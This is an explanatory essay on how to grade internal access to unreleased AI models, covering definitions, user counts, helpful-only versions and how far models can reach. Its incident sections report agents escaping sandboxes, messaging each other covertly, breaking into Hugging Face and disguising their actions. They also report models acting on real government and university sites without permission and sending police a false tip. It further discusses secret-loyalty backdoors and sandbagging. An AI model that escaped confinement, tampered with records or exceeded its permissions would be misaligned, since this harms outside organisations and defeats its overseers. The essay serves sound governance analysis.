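# Grading internal access to unreleased AI models: from narrow research access to company-wide use

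## What is internal deployment, and why grade it?

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies build general-purpose models that write text and computer code, and their staff often work with a new model before any customer does. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report on the governance of internal use from the research organisation Apollo Research. Some systems are only ever used internally. The report mentions one of these, TestGen-LLM, a code-writing tool that Meta ran for Instagram and Facebook.

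Internal deployment covers very different situations. Three researchers might spend a week questioning an isolated copy of a model. Every engineer in the company might also use that model as an agent, which carries out long, multi-step tasks using tools, for example to run code. Those tasks might include work on the software that will train its successor. Grading internal access means sorting such situations into levels and attaching conditions to each, such as a safety review before use begins or monitoring during use.

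### One model's way through the company

Companies order the steps differently and often run several at once, but a typical model starts as a checkpoint, a copy the developer saves during training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can load and use before training ends. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Because those tasks can involve running code, developers try to confine them to sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to limit what a model can affect.

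Developers also run automated tests on successive checkpoints. These are fixed sets of tasks with criteria for scoring the answers. Some measure ability, such as skill at programming or hacking, and others measure alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI, in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), calls such tests proxies because nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what the company's researchers would have guessed. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

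Staff, sometimes with outside experts, then try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model. This is called red teaming. They often use a version without the usual protections, since a refusal would hide what the model is able to do. One such version is the helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) is the company's safety framework, a published policy on which risks call for which safeguards. Under it, Meta typically assesses a model before applying any mitigations, to establish a baseline. When a few named staff use a model for a stated test or study with an end date, they have narrow research access.

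Limited staff use begins when some teams start using the model in their ordinary work. Software companies call this dogfooding, and it doubles as testing. Stix and colleagues worry that developers may learn what a system can do, including its harmful abilities, mainly by using it. The step often has no clear beginning. Pistillo (2026), in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's published report on the model's tests, behaviour and risks. During late training, Anthropic put several checkpoints into provisional internal use, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Training, evaluation and everyday work overlapped, and the number of users grew without any single decision an outsider could identify.

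Company-wide use, or broad internal deployment, means ordinary use across teams for the company's real work. Some developers require a check before this stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic held a 24-hour window to test the alignment of its model Claude Mythos Preview under stress before wide internal use. By Anthropic's own figure, its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the model, which suggests why a developer would be reluctant to wait much longer than a day.

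Internal deployment changes the systems a model can reach as well as the number of its users. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's practice under separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that OpenAI's employees can let an internally deployed model reach the wider internet, Slack, company code and internal infrastructure, and that this access raises the risk.

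Release is the last step, and it also comes in degrees. Meta distinguishes a limited deployment to vetted outside parties, a controlled deployment to a small percentage of product users, a closed release inside Meta's products and an open release of the weights. After any of these, staff can keep using the model internally, perhaps with more permissions than any customer gets, while the next checkpoint starts going through the same steps.

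### Three definitions and a test case

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Meta's definition, models exclusively available to Meta personnel, is worded more narrowly but is very close in effect. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively". They count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks within the developer, even if the public can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure, and they include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

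Suppose a company sells access to a model and also has it write the code that trains the next one. A mistake or deliberate flaw in that code could carry over into the successor. Under Meta's definition this is not internal deployment, because customers also have the model, and the same seems true under Stix and colleagues' definition. Stix and colleagues define a *system* to include the prompts and databases around the model, so the company's own configuration, with its own instructions, might count as a separate system that only staff can use. But how one counts systems seems a poor basis for deciding whether anyone should review the training code. Charnock and colleagues' definition directly includes this case, and they adopted it to cover models of this kind.

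Their definition has gaps of its own. Take an unreleased model that only drafts letters for the personnel department, or one that ten employees are testing and that does no other work. Applied strictly, the three definitions give these answers:

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Meta | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model that also writes training code | No, unless the in-house version counts as a separate system | No | Yes |
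| Unreleased model that drafts personnel letters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreleased model under test by ten employees | Yes | Unclear: Meta counts evaluation before deployment as "development" | No, unless the model itself performs a privileged task |

Charnock and colleagues expect the second row to matter little, since a company that keeps a model to itself will very probably use it for privileged work. They also grant that exclusivity brings its own dangers. Outsiders find it hard to judge the abilities of a model they have never seen, and therefore what a thief could do with it. They propose a separate term, "unreleased models", for these cases.

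It seems better to treat whether outsiders have a model separately from whether it works on the company's training code. The first affects what the public can find out about the model, and the second affects what it could damage. A single definition that tries to track both will misclassify some cases. The broad definition of internal deployment covers any model a company makes available for internal use, whether or not customers also have it. It leaves no cases out, but it leaves most of the details of each case to be described. Pistillo calls internal deployment an umbrella term for scenarios that differ in how exclusive access is, how the model is used and how autonomous it is. Autonomy here means how much a model does between human checks.

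The word "exclusively" is also loose in practice. Stix and colleagues list government partners and outside participants in red-teaming or early-access programmes among the groups that might have access before release, so employment at the developer is only a rough guide to who counts as internal.

### Three layers of internal use

Stix and colleagues set internal use apart from a public product on three layers, which anyone designing grades needs to keep separate.

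One layer is the system itself and its safeguards. A developer can use a model internally at any stage of its safety training, so the internal version may lack restrictions that the public version has. For example, an internal tool built on the helpful-only version would give its users abilities that customers never see. Stix and colleagues expect some pressure toward fewer restrictions on internal systems, because safeguards often reduce what a model can do and a company has weaker commercial reasons to polish a system that customers won't use. This layer also includes what they call affordances, the resources a system can use to act on the world, such as computing power, databases or permission to change code.

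They presented much of this as conjecture, because in April 2025 there was no public evidence about the affordances of internal systems. OpenAI's account of November 2026 provides some evidence for one company, and it supports the guess about broad access. It gives less support to the idea of an unguarded model, since IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies at this stage on the model's alignment, protections built into the surrounding system and real-time monitoring. This is the company's description of its own practice, and it does not show how well the measures work.

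The second layer, privileged access, concerns who can use the system before outsiders can. Stix and colleagues say these users could be the whole company, selected teams or a few individuals such as the leadership, and may also include other AI systems. Access can include control of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every user's request. An employee who can rewrite these instructions could direct the system to act in the employee's own interest.

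Privileged application is what insiders use the system for. In the lightest use, it answers questions and speeds up someone's work. In heavier use, staff give it part of a project and build on the results. In the heaviest use, it works as a virtual colleague that makes its own decisions on whole projects, or it replaces entire teams.

A deployment can be more restricted on one layer and less restricted on another. Three safety researchers using a helpful-only model in a sandbox have the weakest safeguards but the narrowest access. A company that gives all its staff a fully safeguarded model to work unsupervised on live code has strong safeguards, but broad access and the most consequential application. Which deployment deserves the higher grade depends on whether the grade is meant to control, for example, misuse by an insider or damage done by the model on its own.

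### The case for grades

A yes/no label treats ten people testing an isolated copy of a model the same as an agent working across the company. Rules strict enough for the agent would stifle the testing, so the developer would have to accept that or leave the agent almost unrestricted. Meta has four terms for degrees of access outside the company but only one for all internal access, although its framework does commit it to regularly assessing the catastrophic risks of internal use. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of internal access based on need and possibly security clearance.

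The other argument is that reviews, monitoring and reports all need to be tied to a particular moment. Public release provides one, but internal use mostly doesn't, since companies keep retraining, connecting and redeploying their systems. Charnock and colleagues conclude that there are probably no discrete moments at which reporting would come naturally. As part of a wider disclosure scheme, they propose a report after every significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days, but they leave "significant" for later work to define. Grades would be one way to define it, with a move from one level to the next triggering a report. Anthropic's 24-hour window already works this way for a single step, and it depends on someone at the company having decided what counts as wide use.

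### The case against

A low grade may be mistaken for proof that a model is safe. A description such as "five people, isolated copy" covers who can use the model and where it runs, but not what it can do. IT之家, citing OpenAI's post, reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model still in training got past the company's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. No sensible scale would have put that model above the lowest level. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. After a July 2026 incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the company similarly concluded that it cannot rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

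The word "internal" can cause the same confusion. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest future models and reserve them for internal use. The article relies on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, so it is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many employees hold which view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied on the record that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. A company that withholds a model from the public while giving it to thousands of staff and agents has reduced one kind of exposure and may have increased another.

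Developers can also game the grades. If a higher grade brings reviews and paperwork, managers have a reason to call a growing pilot a test for as long as they can. Charnock and colleagues see the same weakness in their own proposal, because a rule that depends on significant changes leaves developers to monitor themselves and could encourage rushed or improper reports.

These objections count against scales that exempt the lowest grade from scrutiny, but a scale need not do that. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and so before anyone deploys the model. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that standard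 as an aspiration. Under such a rule, even a checkpoint that no employee has yet used for work would be subject to conditions, and each wider grade of access would add more.

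## Does it matter how many employees have access, and which ones?

The simplest way to grade internal access is to count the people who have it. Company rules already describe access this way, as when Meta refers to a "small number of experts". The number matters because two other things tend to grow with it.

The chance that somebody misuses or leaks the model rises with the number of users. If, for illustration, each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing it in a given year, whatever the other users do, the chance of at least one case that year is about 0.1% with ten users and about 26% with 3,000.

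Wider access also makes use more varied, which reveals more failures. Three hundred people with different jobs will make requests that three testers, working mostly from a test plan, would not think of. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi disputes much of Anthropic's evidence that its models are not dangerously misaligned, but grants that pilot use inside the company is valuable if the company monitors it properly.

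A larger group of users therefore makes one kind of harm more likely and another kind easier to discover. The calculation above also assumes that all users are alike and don't affect one another. Those two assumptions cause most of the problems with using headcounts.

### Ways of counting

Even the number itself depends on what one counts. Imagine a company with 4,000 employees and two unreleased models in internal use:

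| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts enabled | 3,000 | 300 |
| People who used it this week | 200 | 280 |
| Share of staff with an account | 75% | 7.5% |
| Computing used this week (processor-hours) | 2,000 | 40,000 |

Model A is more widely deployed than model B when measured by accounts, but model B has more weekly users and twenty times the volume of use.

The number of accounts is the better measure of exposure to misuse and theft, since a dormant account still works for whoever steals the password. The number of weekly users is a better guide to how varied the model's use is and how much ordinary work depends on it. But under a rule that requires a review at 250 weekly users, the company could give model A to 3,000 people without a review if fewer than 250 used it each week. Usage volume indicates how much output the company's monitors have to cover. Any count of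 people can be too low if staff reach the model through an internal tool, because the tool may serve hundreds of people through a single account.

Measuring access as a share of staff makes companies of different sizes comparable, but it leaves out people who aren't employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers to help train them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for.

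Anthropic later had one of its models review the exchanges for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The hypothetical rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about five misusers among 50,000 people, so the finding is mildly reassuring, but it depends heavily on the model having flagged the right transcripts.

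The case also shows that wide use can fail to bring its expected benefits. The setting that switched off the filters also kept the traffic from reaching any review system. For eleven months, nobody was checking the 133 million exchanges for misuse, so Anthropic could learn very little about it from them.

### What different roles can do

Stix and colleagues describe three user groups that differ in more than size: the whole company, selected teams, and a few leaders. They recommend full access for selected, security-cleared staff, such as security researchers, and limited or no access for others, such as product and sales teams. They also think permissions should narrow as models become more capable.

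It matters which employees have access because different jobs require different kinds of access. Safety testers need the version with the weakest safeguards, though they can often use it in isolation. Researchers need to alter the model itself. Engineers need the model to work on the company's code, where a mistake can spread into other systems. Most non-technical staff need only a good assistant, so a fully safeguarded version will do. Executives seldom need special access for their daily work, but they are in a position to demand it. Contractors may need only narrow access, and the company usually knows less about them than about its own employees.

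These differences limit what a malicious insider could do. Stix and colleagues give one example of an employee who tampers with the next model's training so that it and later models stay loyal to that employee. Someone who works on training data might manage this, but a salesperson almost certainly couldn't, however many salespeople have accounts.

Companies can't rely on careful hiring alone. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to companies' reports on internal use, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues list personal grievances, ideology and work for a foreign state among insiders' possible motives. They add that leading developers have admitted they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service. They recommend that companies report on their insider defences mainly to regulators, in confidence,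 because the details could help a malicious employee.

### Helpful-only versions

Employees' roles matter more than their number, most clearly when the model will comply with any request. If ten people have a helpful-only version and 3,000 have the ordinary safeguarded one, a malicious user among the ten only has to ask for harmful help. One among the 3,000 has to get past the model's refusals and filters, and each failed attempt may leave a trace.

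On the earlier assumption, the larger group will contain 300 times as many misusers on average. The smaller group is more dangerous only if a misuser with the helpful-only version is expected to do more than 300 times as much harm. That is implausible for everyday misconduct, such as snooping on a colleague's files, but quite plausible for building a weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack, where a well-safeguarded model may give almost no help. So a grade that covers helpful-only versions should depend more on who the users are and what the model can do than on how many users there are.

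There is little evidence on how many employees have such access. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group might use AI to seize power, treats it as normal for employees of AI companies to get helpful-only models. It cites OpenAI's statement that it trains research-only models not to refuse unsafe requests, but that statement doesn't include the number of users.

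An official list of users may also leave out people who have access in practice. Technical staff often fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, and Forethought points out that any such process could produce a model that breaks its original rules. A researcher with permission to fine-tune can therefore obtain something close to a helpful-only version without being on the list for that version. Stix and colleagues add that such variants are hard to track and that other employees may reuse them without checking. People can also end up with a less restricted model by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

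Forethought suggests offering guardrail-free models only through an interface that logs and monitors their use, or requiring several people to approve access. It also raises the option of never training them. That would remove the risk, but testers would lose models they rely on.

### When fewer users are more dangerous

The arguments so far favour small, carefully chosen groups, but Forethought gives a reason to prefer wider access. Seizing power has always taken many people, and some of them refuse. Soldiers disobey orders, officials resign and employees go to the press. If AI systems could do the work instead, a leader would no longer need those people's consent. A few people with exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy or hacking could then be more dangerous than thousands with the same access, because the thousands could keep one another in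 check.

According to the report, access is likely to narrow for two reasons. First, companies will restrict dangerous abilities, even from their own staff, though a chief executive could demand an exemption from limits and monitoring, citing productivity or legal liability. Second, once AI can develop AI, researchers who now need access for their jobs may lose both. The remaining users could then hide the abilities they have access to, perhaps even by instructing a model that is secretly loyal to them to do badly on tests.

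The opening calculation put the chance that a given user misuses the model at 1 in 10,000, but that chance isn't fixed. It may be higher when fewer colleagues would notice.

The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, and Forethought says the models of April 2025 fell well short of this. It also concedes that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model would have been very difficult to do unnoticed at that time, because the work required many technical staff. The danger therefore depends on whether executives still need people who could object, and the number of users is a poor measure of that. Forethought also considers the risk much higher with a single leading developer, though still serious with several.

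There is still a strong case for limiting access, because each additional user might steal or misuse the model. Giving many employees access to models with the most dangerous abilities would be reckless. Stix and colleagues favour need-to-know access, but they expect little or no meaningful oversight if only a company's leaders can use a system and strict confidentiality agreements bind them.

Companies can avoid much of the conflict by separating who can use a model from who knows about it. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than its strongest earlier models. The model will remain for internal use only, according to thezvi, but outsiders know that it exists and roughly how good it is. Forethought recommends sharing this kind of information with a significant number of employees, as well as with officials, legislators and independent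 auditors.

Forethought wants employees and auditors to have access to AI research abilities, because auditors with weaker tools might fail to detect a hidden loyalty. This conflicts with a strict need-to-know policy, which would exclude most of them. Sharing these abilities with several independent parties seems the better compromise, since it keeps the group small without giving any one person exclusive control.

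Access should not get a low grade just because very few people have it. For example, a chief executive's private, open-ended use of an unrestricted model lacks the stated purpose and end date of narrow research access, and perhaps nobody else knows about it.

### A standard for the most privileged insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, recommends an industry-wide standard that doesn't depend on how many employees have access. Once models reach a certain level of capability, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access "will not be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm". The argument has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products and for people who modify models without permission. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, backed by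 controls or monitoring that limit everyone's ability to get around it, including the chief executive's.

However, the standard applies only once AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible. It also describes the standard as a recommendation that it cannot commit to following alone. For its own part, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. In the contractor case, flagged traffic never reached review, which suggests that much can escape such a system.

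Controls on a chief executive also need someone the chief executive can't overrule. Stix and colleagues propose an oversight board with the final say on internal deployment. The board could sit outside the company or within a government agency.

### One person, hundreds of agents

Counting users assumes that each one does roughly one person's work. An engineer who starts 300 agents in an afternoon counts as one account and one weekly user, though the agents may produce far more than the engineer can read. Only the volume of use reflects the difference. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. That share may have started from a tiny base, and it doesn't show the absolute amount of use, but staff growth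 could not plausibly account for such a rise.

Stix and colleagues note that AI systems may become the only users of an internal model, and raise the possibility of giving each system its own identity and access rights, as a company does for an employee. A useful record would then include the agents running at the busiest time, how much work they do and a named person responsible for them.

Limiting how many employees have access also does little to prevent harm that no person intends. In July 2026, according to Transformer, OpenAI models without guardrails left their isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's database. The public never had access to those versions, and giving fewer employees access would probably not have prevented the break-in.

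## Which code, computers and live systems can the model reach?

A model's reach is the code, computers, data, credentials and networks that it can read, change or run. Two employees with the same kind of account may use systems with different reach, such as a chat assistant and an agent that can edit the company's software. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes permissions that companies give internal systems but never give customers: reading the company's private code, writing experimental code, launching training runs and working with other internal AI systems. An internal research system might also run code on company servers and change production systems, the live software that customers and staff rely on.

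These permissions and a few others can be ranked roughly by how much damage they allow. The research cluster in the table is the large group of linked computers on which staff train and test models.

| Reach | What the model can do | Harm that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| No connections | Answer questions in a chat window | Bad advice, or dangerous help for the person asking |
| Reading company code | Search and explain the company's software | Leaks of trade secrets and of details about the company's defences |
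| Writing code for review | Propose changes that a person must approve | Flaws that the reviewer misses |
| Running experiments on the research cluster | Execute its own code | False results, wasted computing, attacks on neighbouring systems |
| Starting training runs | Choose data and settings for another model | Flaws that carry over into the successor |
| Changing production systems | Alter live software | Outages, weakened safeguards, harm to customers |
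| Model weights, credentials, customer data or the open internet | Copy, use or send out what it finds | Theft, privacy breaches, attacks on outsiders, copies of the model outside the company's control |

A model with no connections to code, computers or live systems can cause harm only through the person who reads its answers. That harm can still be severe if the person wants help with a weapon and has a helpful-only version. A model that can read company code can also leak secrets, because its answers can pass them to a colleague who shouldn't have them or to a thief using that colleague's account.

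A model that writes code for review can damage the company's software only if a reviewer lets a flaw through. A model that runs experiments works without this protection, because its code takes effect before anyone reads it. According to Transformer, such a model could sabotage research just by changing some numbers, burying an inconvenient result or steering researchers toward false leads. This is hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

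A model that can start training runs can do longer-lasting harm, because its choice of data affects everything the new model later does. Access to production systems lets the original model do harm faster, since a bad change to live software can reach customers within minutes. A change to the monitoring software could also hide whatever the original model does next.

At the highest level of access, the company may be unable to undo damage the model causes. It can restore a broken service from a backup, but it can't recall stolen weights or customer records. One fear is that a model could copy itself to an outside server and keep running there.

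For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily, and each could withdraw silently or redact non-public information about itself.

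Companies don't grant permissions in the order of the table. A research assistant may have access to the open internet but not to company code, while a programming agent may have the reverse. A useful record would list each permission separately and use the table's ranking only to identify the most serious one.

### Settings and other models

Some permissions matter mainly because they lead to others. Kwon and Casper note that internal users can sometimes change a system's prompt, its behavioural guidelines and its links to other tools. A badly written prompt could unintentionally turn the system toward harmful goals.

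These settings are often files. If a programming agent can edit its own settings files, it may be able to give itself new instructions or connect itself to another tool. Its reach then includes everything those settings could switch on, even if today's settings allow very little. A company that wants to keep such an agent's access at a low grade has to store the settings where the agent can't change them.

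A model can also reach systems through other models. Suppose agent A can only read code and send requests to agent B, which can start training runs. If B carries out every request, A can start training runs too. One way to work out A's reach is to list each system that A can direct or alter, then each system that those can direct or alter, and so on, stopping wherever a person has to approve the step.

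Kwon and Casper doubt that any single check is enough when a system can call other systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training that changes its successors. A filter on requests, a review of outputs or a periodic audit each covers only part of the risk. They add that the deep connections that make internal systems valuable also make it hard to say where one system ends. A grade for the model alone could therefore leave out most of what it can affect. Grading everything the model can direct or alter without a person's approval avoids this, but the company would have to update the grade's scope whenever someone added a connection.

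### Granted reach and effective reach

A model's nominal reach is the access the company has granted it, and its effective reach is what it can actually get to. The two can differ if someone misconfigures the environment, the model breaks through a barrier, or it finds an indirect route that nobody considered.

A setup mistake can widen a model's reach without any skill on the model's part. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests involving a third-party environment and had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a later count of four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without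 internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so its effective reach included every company with a website, not just the closed exercise.

The false instructions don't seem to be entirely to blame. Anthropic tested this in September by editing one transcript to give stronger signs of a real setting. Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking, even though it recognised that real harm had become more likely. Correct instructions would probably have helped in some cases, but this result is a reason not to count an instruction as a barrier. OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but according to Transformer, the model got onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

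Effective reach also depends on the model's skill, so the same sandbox may hold one model but not its successor. The company can look up nominal reach in its permission records, but no record shows effective reach. Effective reach lies somewhere between what the model has reached in past incidents and everything it could reach if every barrier failed.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known gap between nominal and effective reach occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. No employee was using the models for ordinary work, so a scale based on the number of staff users would have put this test at or near the bottom.

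OpenAI intended the agents to have little access. Each had its own sandbox and could install software packages from an internal company service, but the agents were not meant to reach the internet or contact one another. OpenAI had also switched off its usual protections against hacking, as testers often do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve as set.

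According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts of other companies' customers. Between 13 and 19 July, agents returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. In terms of the ladder, agents that OpenAI had confined to running code in isolation had gained credentials, access to the open internet and control over live systems at another company.

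The barrier had already failed in May, when agents in training runs used the same package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of this. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. A known escape should therefore raise a test's reach score, and the score should stay high until someone has attacked the repaired barrier and failed to get through.

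The test conditions limit how far the result applies to everyday staff use. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. In a later experiment, using public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works, were also not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

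Both figures come from tests OpenAI ran itself after the event, when it knew what to look for. A much lower rate might also be less reassuring than it sounds, because agents passed their discoveries to one another. METR traces the main message board to a single agent that had been looking for help with an impossible task.

METR's account is the more independent, but its scope was narrow. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover the training incidents in May or the later attack on OpenAI's cluster, so OpenAI is the only source for them. The three also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

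The incident suggests that the ladder should also include permission for a model to alter the record of its own work. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. It isn't clear how these two findings fit together. Companies work out a model's effective reach largely from such logs, so a model that can change them should score near the top whatever else it can do.

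### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 covers less dramatic behaviour across a wider range of settings. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) says the company began in July by reviewing hacking tests without internet access. It then extended the review to search tests that use real websites, staff use of Claude inside the company, and training environments with an internet connection. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* says most of the incidents occurred in evaluations.

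Anthropic sorted the incidents into four categories: running commands on other organisations' servers, submitting forms without permission, getting past restrictions on data, and evading limits on Claude's web-access tool. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a university's online tool returned an error. The model found a weakness in the site and ran its calculation on the university's server. In another, an unreleased research model couldn't open the practice version of a government form, so it submitted the form on the real site.

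Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not expressly forbid submitting forms.

These cases show that "internet access" is too coarse a category. The July agents had no permission to go online, whereas search tests on real websites need a connection. The designers of those tests wanted the models to look things up, but websites that display information often accept it too. Reading web pages and sending information to them should be separate permissions, with sending requiring the higher level of access. The separation would still be incomplete, because requesting a page sends some information to the site.

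Anthropic considers the cases less severe than some of its earlier incidents and says those identified so far had "minimal real-world impact", according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. That comparison sets a low standard, since the earlier incidents included break-ins at real companies. In September, Anthropic described even those incidents as narrow in scope, because each involved a single model that kept to its exercise and never tried to hide what it had done.

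The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip unacceptable, and the White House described the wider set of incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam and no investigator saw it, but Anthropic could not have counted on that filter. The model could have used the same access to send a more convincing tip, so an incident's outcome is a poor guide to how much reach the model had.

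ITmedia reports that Anthropic cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring work. Ghaffary reports a narrower step, in which the company restricted some types of access during testing. Under either account, the company decided that it had granted too much access for routine tests.

### Reach as granted, or reach if the barrier fails

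The simplest rule is to score the access a company has granted. An auditor could check this against permission records, and the rule would reward developers for isolating their models. But it would also have given a low score to the July test at OpenAI and to the Claude models that a configuration error had put online.

The strictest rule would ignore the barriers and score the model as if it could reach everything behind them. It would have caught both cases, but it would also give a high score to nearly all testing, because most sandboxes run on company computers that connect to other computers. Ten researchers with an isolated copy would get about the same score as an agent with standing access to production systems. Building a better sandbox would not lower a developer's score, and reviewers could not use the scores to tell which cases needed their attention.

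Restricting access can delay research and require more computing, as OpenAI's response to the July incident shows. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and a significant number were still waiting for upgraded environments in August. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment research into the new environments, which suggests that the pause had delayed that work too. A rule that makes every test burdensome also discourages the hacking tests that show how well a company's barriers work.

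Some barriers do hold. In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of its unreleased models. It found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox tools to reach external resources. Models had made use of configuration errors, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Scoring all of these tests as if the models had unrestricted internet access would have exaggerated the danger.

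A compromise is to score the reach that would follow from the worst single failure:

| Case | As granted | If the worst single barrier fails | If every barrier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with two independent barriers between it and the internet | Running code in isolation | Research cluster | Open internet |
| Sandbox that shares a service with its own internet connection | Running code in isolation | Open internet | Open internet |
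| Agent that writes production code for review | Writing code for review | Production systems | Production systems and whatever they connect to |

The first two sandboxes look the same on paper, but only the first has a second barrier if one fails. The rule gives developers a reason to build that second barrier. OpenAI's repairs have a similar aim. Its new network controls are meant to stop one compromised workload or supporting service from opening a path, by itself, to the internet or to other internal networks. The company's technical report recommends overlapping, independent controls for each security objective because "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

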